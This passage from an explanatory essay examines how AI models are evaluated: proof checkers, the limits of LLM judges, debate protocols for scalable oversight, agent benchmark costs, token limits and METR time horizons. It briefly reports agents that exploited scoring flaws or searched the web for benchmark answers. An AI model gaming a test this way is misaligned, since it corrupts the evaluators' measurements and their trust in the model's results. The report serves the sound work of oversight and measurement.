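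Rerunning the method saves examples but not computation. Ngo and Kim also show that protocols based on averages can't always avoid heavy computation. Checking k averages takes a number of examples proportional to log k, and by Mutreja and Shafer's limit, verifying that a model is near-best takes at least on the order of √d examples. So k must grow exponentially with √d. For d = 10,000, that is about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, averages, ignoring the constant in the exponent.

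### Proving single answers instead

A user who needs one correct answer may not care how well the model does on average. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training models to prove each answer to a fixed checking procedure. For any input and any model, the procedure must have at most a small probability of accepting a wrong answer. A poorly trained model will often fail to produce a valid proof, but the same limit applies to its wrong answers.

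One of their examples is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 391 and 299 is 23. As proof, it supplies the numbers −3 and 4. The checker confirms that 23 divides both 391 and 299, and that

$$-3\times 391+4\times 299=23.$$

Any number that divides both 391 and 299 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 23, so no common divisor can be larger than 23. The check takes two divisions, two multiplications and an addition. It would take the same work if the model had a thousand times as many parameters.

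Proof assistants such as Lean extend this to mathematics in general. A person or a model writes every step of a proof in a formal language, and a small program, Lean's kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof that settled Erdős problem 728, a question about when one product of factorials divides another. Sothanaphan then translated the proof into ordinary mathematical writing in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. Because the kernel had checked the proof, people could trust the result without knowing how reliable either system was.

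The time Lean takes to check a proof depends on the proof's length and the calculations in it. More capable models may prove harder theorems with longer proofs, so checking can still take longer, but training compute doesn't directly affect the time. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask. This mattered for problem 728 because Erdős's wording allowed trivial solutions, and mathematicians had to reconstruct the intended question.

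Proofs also change what a tester needs to measure. If a sound checker rejects every wrong answer, the bank that needed about 30 million error-free additions only has to measure how often the model fails to produce a valid proof. The bank can see these failures and send them to another system, so an estimate to within two percentage points may be good enough. The checker can also grade this test without an answer key.

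Many computational problems have solutions with short proofs. A conflict-free timetable proves that a school can schedule its classes, and two smaller factors prove that a number isn't prime. Engineers can also prove that a program meets a formal specification. It is often harder to prove that no solution exists. For example, there may be no short proof that every possible timetable has a conflict. Similarly, a delivery company can check that a route is under 100 kilometres much more easily than it can check that no shorter route exists.

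A checker can verify more kinds of answers if it can question the prover. In complexity theory, the theorem IP = PSPACE implies that a fast checker that can ask follow-up questions can verify the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. The prover may need an enormous amount of computation to answer the questions. All these methods also require a precise definition of a correct answer, which people don't have for a persuasive essay or a good summary.

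## Who judges the answers of a model better than its judges?

Under Hoeffding's bound, a tester needs 4,612 examples to certify average accuracy to within two percentage points, and has to know whether the model's answer to each one is right. A proof checker can decide this for some tasks. For most others, the verdict has to come from a person who can do the task well, or from an answer key by such a person. We call a verdict of this quality a *trusted label*. The number of trusted labels a tester needs doesn't depend on the size of the model, but fewer people can supply them as models improve.

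Suppose a doctor marks 1,000 of a model's answers and misjudges 5% of both the right and the wrong ones. If 20 answers are wrong, the doctor will on average reject 19 of them, along with 49 correct ones. The model's error rate will appear to be 6.8% instead of 2%, and most of the apparent errors will be the doctor's mistakes. Faulty answer keys cause the same problem in benchmarks.

*EuroExec* (2026), which had human experts judge models' work on business decisions, notes that adding newer models gets harder with time because the organisation loses access to the original experts. A new group would give different numbers, so a fair comparison requires repeating the whole study.

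Testers therefore often let a language model do the marking. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made an early case for this. Human ratings are costly, and it is extremely hard to write a rule-based program that marks open-ended answers without a reference answer. A judge model can instead pick the better of two answers or score a single answer. But *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) points out that more advanced models give more sophisticated responses, which take stronger judges to evaluate.

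### How an accurate judge can reverse a ranking

Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets only 5 of the other 20 right, while B gets 15. On those 20 questions, the judge marks right answers as errors and wrong answers as correct. Model A therefore scores 95% and model B 85%, although their true accuracies are 85% and 95%.

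Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal happens on yes-or-no questions whenever the models correctly answer every question that the judge answers correctly. Real models fit this pattern closely enough to distort rankings. When Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU correctly, supplied the answer key, the ranking of the benchmark's ten best models changed a great deal.

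A high rate of agreement with experts does little to ensure that a judge ranks models correctly. If a judge agrees with the trusted labels on a share r of each model's answers, the average score it gives a model can still be off by up to 1 − r in either direction, so it can swap two models whose true scores differ by less than 2(1 − r). To rule this out for models two percentage points apart, the judge needs 99% agreement on each of them. It matters more whether the judge's errors depend on the model. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise a random wrong one, and the ranking hardly changed.

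### Correcting a judge with a few trusted labels

If the tester has some trusted labels, they can measure the judge's bias and subtract it. This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. The judge marks N answers that no expert has seen, and both the judge and the experts mark n others. Write $\bar j_N$ for the judge's average score on the large set, and $\bar j_n$ and $\bar s_n$ for the judge's and the experts' averages on the small one. The estimate of the model's true accuracy is

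$$\hat\theta=\bar j_N+(\bar s_n-\bar j_n).$$

The bracket estimates how far the judge is off. On average it cancels the judge's bias exactly, however bad the judge is.

Suppose experts mark 500 answers and accept 400 of them, or 80%. The judge accepts 420 of the same answers, or 84%, including 40 that the experts rejected. On 100,000 other answers, the judge accepts 83%. The estimate is 83% + (80% − 84%) = 79%.

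Another way to read this calculation is that the experts' sample was slightly easier than average, since the judge accepted more of it, so the experts' 80% should come down a little. How far depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. The tester can multiply the adjustment by a number λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar s_n+\lambda\,(\bar j_N-\bar j_n)$$

Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only the experts' labels. The best λ in the example is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 79.35%. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is 3.5 points with the experts' labels alone and 2.8 points with the judge's verdicts added. Reaching 2.8 points without the judge would take about 780 expert labels instead of 500.

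Adding more of the judge's verdicts barely helps after that. Even with an unlimited supply, the trusted labels count for at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the example, ρ² is 0.36 and the factor is 1.56. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better if it sees only right-or-wrong scores from random samples.

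High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee a high correlation with their verdicts. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and the judge accepts a random 95% of answers without reading them. The judge agrees with the experts on 90.5% of answers, and the average score it gives is exactly right. But its verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct, so they don't reduce the number of expert labels needed.

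### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues concerns judges that are no better than the model under test. Let b be the share of answers the model gets right. If the judge agrees with the trusted labels on at least half of the answers but on no more than a share b, then ρ² is at most ½. Such a judge can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed, so a tester who would have needed 4,612 without it still needs about 2,300.

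The paper's proof uses calculus to work through the possible error patterns, but there is a shorter one. Someone sees the judge's verdict on an answer and has to guess whether the answer is right. Following the judge succeeds at most a share b of the time, and doing the opposite succeeds at most half the time. Ignoring the verdict and always guessing "right" succeeds a share b of the time. So the verdict doesn't improve the best guess, which still fails on a share 1 − b of answers.

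Let r be the chance that an answer is right given the verdict. The uncertainty left after the verdict, measured as variance, is the average of r(1 − r). The larger of r and 1 − r is at least ½, so r(1 − r) is at least half the smaller one. The smaller one averages 1 − b, the failure rate of the best guess, so the remaining variance is at least (1 − b)/2. The variance without a judge is b(1 − b), which is less than 1 − b, so the verdicts remove at most half of it.

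A judge can come close to this limit. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right, and the judge rejects all five wrong answers along with five correct ones. Every answer it accepts is correct, so uncertainty remains only about the ten it rejects, half of which are wrong. With this judge, each trusted label is worth as much as 1.9 labels without it.

A judge can save more trusted labels if it makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes a fraction κ of the model's errors, it can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by a factor of at most 2/κ. To replace nine tenths of them, the judge must make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. If the next model halves its error rate, the judge must also halve its own for the same saving to remain possible. This is a form of P2 that concerns the quality of the evaluator rather than the number of examples.

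The savings in the experiments were below the theoretical limit. On MMLU, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' replies, the factor with GPT-4 as the judge came close to two for some models but never reached it. Savings increased somewhat when the judge reported a probability instead of a plain verdict. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, this change raised the factor slightly above two for a model five points less accurate than the judge, but not for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate.

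Dorner and colleagues also split MMLU into its 57 subjects, since a judge that is weaker overall might be stronger in some of them. With GPT-4 judging two stronger models, the factor stayed below two in every subject. The theorem does not rule out larger savings on tasks where judging an answer is much easier than producing it. It also applies to human judges, so if crowdworkers are less accurate than the model, their labels can save at most half of the experts' work.

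### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

A tester who knew a judge's error rates exactly would need no further trusted labels to measure a model's accuracy. Suppose the judge flags as wrong 60% of the model's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If it flags 17% of all answers, the share e of wrong answers satisfies 0.6e + 0.05(1 − e) = 0.17, so e is about 22% and the model's accuracy is about 78%.

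But those error rates may change with the model. If a new model's mistakes are subtler and the judge flags only 40% of them, the same 17% implies an accuracy of 66%. Using error rates measured on last year's model could therefore overstate accuracy by 12 points, and the tester couldn't detect this from the judge's verdicts.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, and confines the judge's error rates to plausible ranges. This may bias the estimate slightly, but makes it vary less from sample to sample. On synthetic and real tasks, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

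This method falls outside the theorem of Dorner and colleagues, which covers only unbiased estimates, but in practice it doesn't exceed the theorem's limit by much. Shen and colleagues calculate the plausible ranges from the same trusted labels, so the ranges add no outside information about the judge. A 30% lower error is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many labels, and the gains were largest when there were few labels. Saving far more labels would require reliable bounds on the judge's errors from some other source, and those bounds would have to hold for models better than any the tester has seen.

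### Can a model mark its own work?

Murty and colleagues' principle P3 says that self-evaluation can't support a claim of intelligence if the evaluator comes directly from the model. A consistent model that accepts only the answers it would have given always passes its own test. Its verdicts never vary, so their correlation with the truth is zero, and prediction-powered inference gains nothing from them.

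Their framework does allow testing a training procedure against itself, as long as the two copies learn from separate samples. Suppose each copy gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and which ones it misses depends on chance differences in its sample. The two copies will disagree on about 18% of questions. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so the tester can tell that their average error rate is at least 9% without any trusted labels.

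Training copies on separate samples exposes only errors that vary from one training run to the next. If both copies give the same wrong answers to 10% of questions, because the training data lack something or the procedure always learns the same shortcut, they agree on every question and look perfect. This is a concern for leading language models, which share many failures.

Self-evaluation can still be useful for other purposes. Murty and colleagues mention using it to help human evaluators and to make models more honest. When a model identifies a flaw in its own answer, a person who checks the flaw relies on the model only to locate it and judges it themselves.

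### Judging research proposals

The shortage of trusted labels is worst where experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, using the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

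Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgements made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that researchers agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. The scoring and discussion sessions were scheduled to take about 90 researcher-hours, or roughly an hour for each pair in the finished benchmark.

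The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs, and the lowest-scoring model agreed on about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is only narrowly above chance. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort, but didn't help most of the other models. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were told not to.

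Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

A judge that agrees with experts 60% of the time saves almost no expert labels. If experts and judge each prefer either side about half the time, 60% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.2, and 100 expert labels combined with the judge's are as informative as 104 expert labels alone. At 77% agreement, the figure would be about 141.

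The benchmark also has a ceiling. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and the labels and the other researchers' choices are equally accurate, with independent errors. Agreement of 77% then means that each is right about 87% of the time. A model that always picked the better proposal would match only 87% of the labels, and its score wouldn't show whether the mismatches came from superior judgement or ordinary error. One reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

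*TasteVal* (2026) compares the taste of AI systems with that of human experts in experimental research. In this field, evaluators can in principle judge ideas by outcomes instead of opinions, because someone can run the experiments and see which idea worked. This is practical when results arrive quickly, but much harder for a proposal to reduce risks from AI systems that don't exist yet.

### Letting models argue in front of a judge

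Debate is meant to reduce the work needed to get each trusted label. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The person may be able to settle the one point that decides the dispute even if they can't judge the whole question.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies questions that a person could answer by following a long procedure in which some steps call for human judgement, such as whether a source supports a statement. One model writes out every step, a second model names a step that it says is wrong, and the person checks only that step. An honest second model can find any mistake by working through the procedure itself, and a challenge to a correct step fails. The models' work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the procedure, while the person still makes a single judgement.

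People's judgements can vary, so the same paper treats each one as a probability. Suppose shifting all the probabilities by a small amount shifts the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The person then must make on the order of K² judgements, because errors much smaller than 1/K can't change the outcome, and measuring a probability to within 1/K takes about K² trials. The number of judgements doesn't otherwise depend on the length of the procedure. But if an argument has a thousand uncertain steps that must all hold, K is about a thousand and the guarantee requires on the order of a million judgements.

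*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For a yes-or-no question that a circuit of s logic gates can answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. One debater states the value on every wire, and the other names a faulty gate, which takes log₂ s bits. The judge reads that name and three more bits, the values of the gate's two inputs and its output. For a trillion gates the total is about 43 bits, and a computation a thousand times larger adds only about ten bits. In this setting, the judge's effort grows with the logarithm of the models' computation.

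These protocols rely on the honest debater being able to find the mistake. Suppose the other debater claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime and divides the claim into a million parts, each stating that no factor lies in a certain range. The honest debater can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, but finding the false part would mean finding a factor, which may be infeasible. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

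*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) has the opponent give a probability for each part instead of naming a false one. The first debater must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. A debater who doesn't know which part is false can't reliably exploit the opponent's uncertainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one.

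The proof assumes that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. The argument about the prime number isn't stable, because if each of a million parts has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being false, at least one is false with probability 63%. The guarantee is useful only for questions that have a stable argument for the right answer, and it is unclear how many important questions do.

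*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested a simpler form of debate, in which two models argued about a story that the judge couldn't read and a tool verified their quotations from it. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on more kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate worked better than hearing from a single model assigned to argue for one answer. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone. On tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less skill, the results were mixed. Debaters can give the judge a missing fact by quoting the text, but a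 judge that can't follow their reasoning may still pick the wrong side.

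## What does each test cost as models grow more capable?

Hoeffding's bound gives the number of questions a tester has to ask, but not their price. Suppose a model reads 500 tokens and writes 500 for each of 4,612 short questions. In September 2025, Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written for Claude Opus 4.1, so the whole test would have cost about $200. If each item is instead a hacking challenge on which the model may use up to 50 million tokens, a test with the same margin of error could cost $3.5 million even at the lower rate.

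For n tasks, the total is roughly

$$\text{cost}=n\,(r\,c+h),$$

where r is the number of runs per task, c is the average cost of a run, and h is the cost of preparing a task and checking the results. The margin of error determines n. The other three quantities tend to rise as models become more capable, because testers give them longer tasks and want to know how reliably they succeed.

### What testers pay to evaluate agents

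The best public cost figures come from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs, each an attempt at one task, cost about $40,000. On average, a run cost less than $2 and used about 115,000 tokens. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 to test one agent on eight of these benchmarks.

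The costs behind these averages vary widely. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, collects costs from many benchmarks. Each figure below is for one pass by one agent.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data analysis tasks | $0.19 to $77 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $4 to $1,600 |
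| GAIA | Questions that need web search and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replication of 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

The cost of running a single benchmark can vary several hundredfold, depending on the model, the number of tokens allowed and the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Spending more doesn't reliably improve results. On one web navigation benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 completed 40% of tasks, while another completed 42% for $171. Kapoor and colleagues also found that setting models to reason for longer lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons.

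Older tests could be expensive too. In 2022, running one language model on the 42 scenarios of HELM, a broad benchmark, cost between $85 and $10,926 in fees. But that paid for a very large number of short questions, while PaperBench costs about as much as the top of that range for only 20 tasks.

Grading can add substantially to the cost of a test. In PaperBench, each attempt to replicate a paper cost about $400 in model fees, and a small judge model graded it for $66. A stronger judge would have cost about $830 per paper, roughly twice as much as the attempt. If better models need better judges, grading costs will rise as models improve.

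### Longer tasks and repeated runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured how much more computation longer tasks require. Its paper *More compute, more capability* covers 78 hacking challenges and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For each task, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it. Token use grew as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent about five to ten times as many tokens.

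Using the successful run with the fewest tokens makes it less likely that the trend comes only from agents wasting tokens on long tasks. But individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and AISI has tested it only in software and hacking. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These figures rise faster than the fitted exponent implies, so they can only be rough.

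A tester who keeps using the same tasks avoids this increase, but the tasks soon become too easy to separate the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest estimates of the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. If AISI's exponent continues to hold, tests that keep up with the time horizon need five to ten times as many tokens per task each year, but the number of tasks can stay the same.

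Repeated runs multiply this cost. METR's standard procedure uses six runs per task. On τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, one agent completed 60% of tasks in a single run but only 25% in every one of eight runs. Hugging Face calculates that running everything in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

### A limited run gives only a lower bound

Testers usually stop a run after a set number of tokens. Let S(t) be the share of runs in which the model produces a correct answer within t tokens. S(t) can't fall as t rises, so a score measured at one limit is a lower bound on the score from the same procedure at a higher limit. The measured score may be close to the model's best performance or far below it.

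McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the usual limits conceal in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and when its working text grew too long, it continued from a summary. Each model made five runs per task with feedback from the software on whether each answer was right, and five without.

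The table gives the average gain from raising the usual token limit, in points on each benchmark's scale.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Higher limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
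| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The gains in software were small partly because the token limits were already high and the new ones were less than twice as large. AISI reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

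The gains in mathematics and expert knowledge varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 tasks. The gains also depend on what counts as success. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised success by 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points without it. People who ask such questions usually have no answer key, so the larger gain overstates what the model would do for them. Someone trying to break into a computer, however, can see whether an attempt has worked.

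AISI's hacking tests show that a token limit can make models look much less capable than they are. Models solved about 8% of the challenges only after using at least ten million tokens. No model with a limit below 30 million tokens completed a simulated attack on a computer network that was estimated to take an expert about 20 hours. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, its estimate of the longest hacking tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to 14.

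The token limit also affected the apparent rate of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A tester who keeps the same limit from year to year may therefore underestimate new models by more than old ones.

Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to set a low token limit. AISI explained that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, models solved so many tasks that it couldn't calculate their time horizons (quoted in METR, 2026). A limit can keep an old test useful for comparing models, but the result then no longer shows the most they can do.

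### Is the ceiling too expensive to find?

A tester could keep raising the token limit until the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues counted a score as levelled off if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the range. By this standard, none of the six models' scores had levelled off on TerminalBench at ten million tokens, and none of ten models' scores had levelled off on the hacking challenges at 50 million.

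Scores can also keep rising over a very large number of attempts. METR's note recounts results for AlphaCode, a programming system that solved almost no problems in one attempt, over 15% with a thousand attempts, and over 30% with a million. A test that stopped at a thousand attempts would have missed about half the problems the system could solve with a million, but running the full million took a thousand times as much computation.

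Noam Brown of OpenAI thinks that measuring the limit of a model's capabilities may be unaffordable. The newsletter Signal to Noise quotes his argument that an accurate benchmark result can take dozens of runs on each of hundreds of problems. If each run used $1 million of inference, testing a new model could cost billions. For example, 24 runs on each of 200 problems would cost $4.8 billion.

A less ambitious test would still be expensive. By Hoeffding's bound, estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes 185 independent tasks. With one $1 million run per task, that comes to $185 million. A single success can show that a model can do something dangerous, so the expense is hardest to avoid when the tester wants to conclude that the model can't.

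In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, Brown proposes reporting performance as a curve against inference compute instead of as a single number. A curve shows whether the score was still rising when the test ended, but not where it would have stopped. Brown also wants developers' safety policies to account for realistic high spending. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget for each test by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows.

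### People take as long as the task does

Someone usually has to spend eight hours on a task to establish that it takes a person eight hours. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The cost rises in proportion to the length of the task. If three people each attempt a 40-hour task at $150 an hour, their time costs $18,000. For a hundred such tasks, it costs $1.8 million.

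On RE-Bench, a METR benchmark with seven AI research tasks, one pass by an agent takes between $140 and $840 of computing time. The human comparison consisted of 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, which would cost about $85,000 at $150 an hour. Testers can reuse the human results for later models until the tasks become too easy for them.

METR's tasks quickly became too easy to measure the most capable models reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in the original set had taken people eight hours or less. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable even with an enlarged set. When a model succeeds on nearly everything, its estimated time horizon depends on the few long tasks it fails and on the shape of the curve that analysts fit to the results. In another note, METR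 (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for older models less.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that no person had completed. Counting the failures raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the data support the estimated rate of progress much better than any particular time horizon.

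METR's November 2026 tests include much longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues report time horizons of up to 27 hours where answers can be checked. Other tasks have no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs, finding none useful. For tasks like this, experts must score each new model's designs because they can't reuse the scores they gave earlier ones.

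Testers also have to check what agents did during a run. METR looks for runs in which an agent exploited a scoring flaw instead of doing the task, and several people review each suspicious one. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched the web for a benchmark's answers. They also note that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in the original version of an airline customer service test. The roughly 1,000 runs in METR's complete procedure should take about a day, but with repairs and reviews the procedure usually takes at least one or two weeks.

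To avoid paying for human attempts, METR (2026) used the public record of a project in which programmers compete to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model both suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the program further. The human figure is very uncertain, but getting it took two interviews instead of hundreds of hours of paid work.

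### When evaluation costs more than training

In some fields, evaluation already takes far more computation than training. The Well is a collection of 16 scientific datasets, including simulations of fluids and exploding stars. To evaluate a new network design, researchers train it from scratch on each dataset with five learning rates. These 80 training runs take 12 hours each, for a total of 960 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. Hugging Face puts the cost at about $2,400, compared with $30 for a single training run.

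In this case, evaluation effort clearly grows in proportion to training compute. If each training run took a hundred times as much computation, so would the evaluation, although the number of runs would still be 80. But the tester has to run the training procedure more than once because the claim under test, like pseudointelligence, is about the procedure. Measuring the accuracy of one finished model takes no training.

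Evaluation can also cost more than training when developers test a small model at many stages of its training. Hugging Face cites research that found this could happen with the 2,464 checkpoints of the Pythia model family.

### Comparing the bill with a frontier training budget

For the largest language models, evaluation is still cheap compared with training. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token and training it about 6N, so an evaluation that processes T tokens takes up this share of the compute used to train on D tokens:

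$$\frac{2NT}{6ND}=\frac{T}{3D}.$$

Making a model larger increases the compute needed for each test and for each training step by the same factor, so the ratio between the two doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so an evaluation would have to process about 47 trillion tokens to use as much computation as training did. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard used about 2.5 billion tokens for all nine of its models. Processing that many tokens with a model like Llama 3.1 405B would take about 0.005% of training compute. Five runs on each of AISI's 71 hacking challenges, with 50 million tokens per run, would take about 0.04%. These figures are rough because very long texts take more computation per token, while software that reuses earlier calculations can reduce that computation.

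A comparison in dollars gives a similar answer. Hugging Face estimates that training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million. With eight repeats, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would cost about $36,000 per model, less than 0.1% of the training cost. Brown's hypothetical $4.8 billion test would cost 48 to 96 times as much as training.

Evaluation that uses a tiny share of compute today could use a large share later if it grows faster than training. With compute split evenly between parameters and data, the number of training tokens, D, grows about 2.2-fold a year. Tests that keep up with METR's time horizon need five to ten times as many tokens each year, so their share of training compute would rise 2.2- to 4.5-fold a year. Starting from 0.04%, it would reach 100% in about five to ten years. This assumes that two recent trends continue for much longer than anyone has observed them.

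The cost of testing to a fixed standard falls over time. METR's note quotes a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that a given level of performance becomes dramatically cheaper, while frontier performance still requires higher spending. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve in four of six benchmarks. A company that has used the same test of customer service agents for three years can expect to pay less for it each year, but a safety institute testing the limits of the newest model should expect to pay more.

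Developers can also use inference compute in place of some training compute, which shifts some of the compute from training to testing. AISI's figures allow a rough comparison between the two. Allowing models 20 times as many tokens made their time horizon for hacking tasks about seven times as long. AISI had earlier found that this time horizon doubles every 4.7 months when the token allowance is fixed, so the same gain would take about 13 months. In that time, training compute grows about sixfold and training methods also improve.

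In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training and inference compute under more controlled conditions, using programs that learned to play Hex. With ten times the training compute, a program could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the compute during a game. If a language model developer could make the same trade in reverse, using a tenth of the training compute and 15 times the inference compute, every test would take 15 times as much compute. The ratio of evaluation compute to training compute would then rise 150-fold, with no change in the model's capabilities.

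### Do policies and laws tie testing to compute?

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), its plan for managing dangerous capabilities, required new evaluations after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. It also required evaluations every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The October 2024 version kept the factor of four but lengthened the interval to six months.

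Under a rule like this, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of compute. A thousandfold increase in compute is about five successive fourfold increases, so it requires five rounds. The rule sets when to test but not how much the company should spend on each round.

The version that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold based on the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more compute. No benchmark score can settle whether this has happened. METR staff spent months investigating the question with special access to Anthropic's internal information, and the public version of their report is heavily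 redacted.

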